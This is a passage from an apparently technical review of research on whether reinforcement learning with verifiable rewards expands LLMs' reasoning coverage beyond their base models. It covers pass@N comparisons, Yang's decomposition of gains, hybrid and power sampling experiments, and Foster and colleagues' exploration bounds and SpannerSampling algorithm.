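| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

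On the 821 test problems, pass@1 nearly tripled, but pass@256 fell by 5 percentage points, or about 43 problems. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, including all 19 that a trained version solved.

The paper's own data don't support its claim that base models consistently overtake trained ones. In a comparison of six training algorithms, three produced models with a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the test problems above. All six did so on MATH500, where the base model already reached 96.2%.

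The KL-regularized objective does not itself cause the loss of coverage. With right-or-wrong rewards, its optimum, the tilted policy, multiplies the probability of every correct response to a prompt by the same factor, which is greater than 1 if the prompt has both correct and incorrect responses. This raises p, and therefore pass@N, on every such prompt. With β = 0.1, p would rise from 0.001 to 0.96. So the loss must come from how training approximates the optimum, or from leaving out the KL penalty, as Yue and colleagues did in the run above.

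A likely cause is that training rarely samples a correct response to a hard problem. With eight samples per problem, as in that run, a problem with p = 0.001 yields at least one correct response only 0.8% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that training has nothing to reinforce when no sample is correct, and that the loss of diversity can make rare correct solutions disappear. Yue and colleagues found that 32 samples per problem preserved coverage slightly better than eight. Raising the trained model's temperature to match the variety of the base model's outputs recovered only part of the difference in coverage.

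### Guesses and longer training

One objection to pass@N is that it counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the correct answer 23% of the time, and 1,024 guesses would include it 64% of the time. Guessing should help base models more than trained ones, since base models' answers vary more. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, 16 responses contained 9.4 different final answers on average before training and 8.0 after.

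Wen and colleagues (2025) replied to Yue and colleagues by checking models' reasoning as well as their answers. They argue that rewarding correct answers implicitly encourages correct reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that such rewards do not guarantee it.

Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand. For each model, there were 25 GSM8K problems that it solved, but in less than 5% of its attempts. The base model gave at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME problems that were hard to guess, the base model did so for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but programming tasks show the same reversal at large N, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. Guessing therefore does not seem to explain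 the whole effect.

Another reply is that the training runs were too short. The 2025 paper *ProRL* reported that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve, whereas in the run above, more steps lowered pass@256. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested this with 20 publicly released models, including ProRL v2. Each model and its starting model made eight attempts per problem under the same token limit. Yang divided the change in pass@1 into three parts:

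- Finishing is the part due to answering before the token limit.
- Reliability is the part due to being right more often once finished.
- Reach is the part due to problems that the starting model finished and got wrong all eight times, minus the same quantity with the two models' roles reversed.

On physics problems, finishing added an average of 1.7 points, reliability 2.6 and reach 0.3. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four physics and math sets. Across the 20 models, the number of training steps was only weakly related to reach.

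ProRL v2's entire physics gain came from finishing answers within the token limit. Its reach would be 6.7 points if we also counted problems that the starting model never solved but sometimes ran out of tokens on. That count is generous, because starting models often solved such problems when Yang gave them more tokens.

Eight attempts are too few to distinguish a success probability of 0.01 from zero, so Yang also resampled the starting model on 121 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. The starting model solved 87 of them within 56 more attempts per problem. Training may have extended coverage so little partly because all the starting models had already learned long-form reasoning, which left less for reinforcement learning to add.

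### Is it only sharpening?

In the 2026 experiments, the base models again caught up at large N. The table gives the percentage of the 120 AIME problems solved. The third row for each model size is a hybrid that Zhang and colleagues built. It samples from the base model except where the base and trained models disagree about the most likely next token, which happens for about 4% of tokens. For those tokens, it uses the trained model's choice.

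| Model | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, hybrid | 27.2 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 72.5 |

The trained models kept a clear lead up to N = 64, so a developer who can draw at most 64 samples does better with a trained model, even if its coverage is lower at N = 256.

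At N = 256, the smaller hybrid's solve rate was 6.1 points higher than the trained model's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 11.0. It was also 5.9 points higher than the base model's, but the interval for that difference just includes zero. The trained model's token choices can thus be useful in ways that its own pass@256 does not measure. The hybrid runs both models at every step, so it is a diagnostic rather than a practical method.

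If reinforcement learning only sharpened the base model, power sampling from that model should reproduce most of the gain from training. It reproduced 18% to 27% of the gain for three pairs of models on MATH-500, and gave no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling on AIME. This is evidence against the simplest version of the sharpening account, although practical samplers only approximate the power distribution. Even so, much of the gain may have little to do with new knowledge. The smaller base model recovered 35% of the gain in pass@1 when Zhang and colleagues forced it to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word.

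A much smaller test supports the view that training mostly makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. But the paper also concludes that sustained training can modestly improve reasoning.

All these comparisons between base and trained models use open models with at most 32 billion parameters. They don't show whether the strongest models of 2026 can solve problems that their base models cannot. Outsiders cannot repeat the test on the leading closed models because the developers do not release the base versions.

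Training could also plausibly exceed the base model's coverage. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can improve simple skills on problems the model already solves, then combine them into longer solutions that were absent before. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.2. It gets all ten right about once in 10 million attempts, so sampling would practically never find a solution. If training on easier problems raises the probability to 0.9 per step, the model solves the whole problem 35% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* similarly argues that hard problems need some outside structure before a model can learn from rewards.

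### When exploration can escape the base model's coverage

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, distinguish two costs of learning. One is feedback, the number of responses for which the algorithm requests a reward. The other is computation, the number of responses it draws. They study models of the form

π_θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩/β),

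where φ(y) is a list of d numerical features of the response and θ is the list of weights to learn. The target is the tilted policy for the true reward, and C∞ is its uniform coverage coefficient.

Training that collects rewards only for the current model's outputs can need about as many rewards as the smaller of C∞ and exp(R_max/β). The exploration algorithm XPO instead needs about d²/ε² rewards, ignoring logarithmic factors, to get within ε of the best objective value, however poor the coverage is.

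But exploration does not remove the computational burden. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough d, Foster and colleagues prove that on some problems every algorithm of this kind must either request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw about as many responses as the smaller of C∞ and exp(1/(2β)). Each of these problems has a single good response. An algorithm can find it by searching for the right θ, which takes a number of tries exponential in d, or by sampling from the base model until it turns up.

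Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps both costs close to these limits:

1. Draw many pairs of responses from the base model. Request rewards for a pair only if the difference between its features is unlike those of earlier pairs.
2. Fit a reward function to the rewards collected so far.
3. Use rejection sampling from the base model to draw a response that this function favors, ignoring its predictions where the earlier pairs give too little information.
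4. Request rewards for the new response and an ordinary draw, then repeat from step 2.

The number of rewards depends on d, β and the target accuracy, but not on C∞, while the number of draws is proportional to C∞. This suits tasks where drawing a response takes little compute but judging it takes an expert or a slow proof checker. Foster and colleagues also show that changing only the training objective, as XPO does, cannot achieve both kinds of efficiency in general, so the extra sampling from the base model is necessary.

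The lower bound is for the worst case, and the hard problem has only one prompt, so an algorithm has no easier prompts to learn from. Foster and colleagues also describe a way to avoid this bound. If an algorithm can explore one token or short passage at a time, token-level coverage can replace coverage of whole responses. Suppose a good response requires 100 choices between two tokens, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. Coverage of the whole response is then 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, but coverage at each step is only 2. The theorem needs a stronger assumption than the other results do, namely that a model generating one token at a time can represent the optimal policy in terms of the known features.
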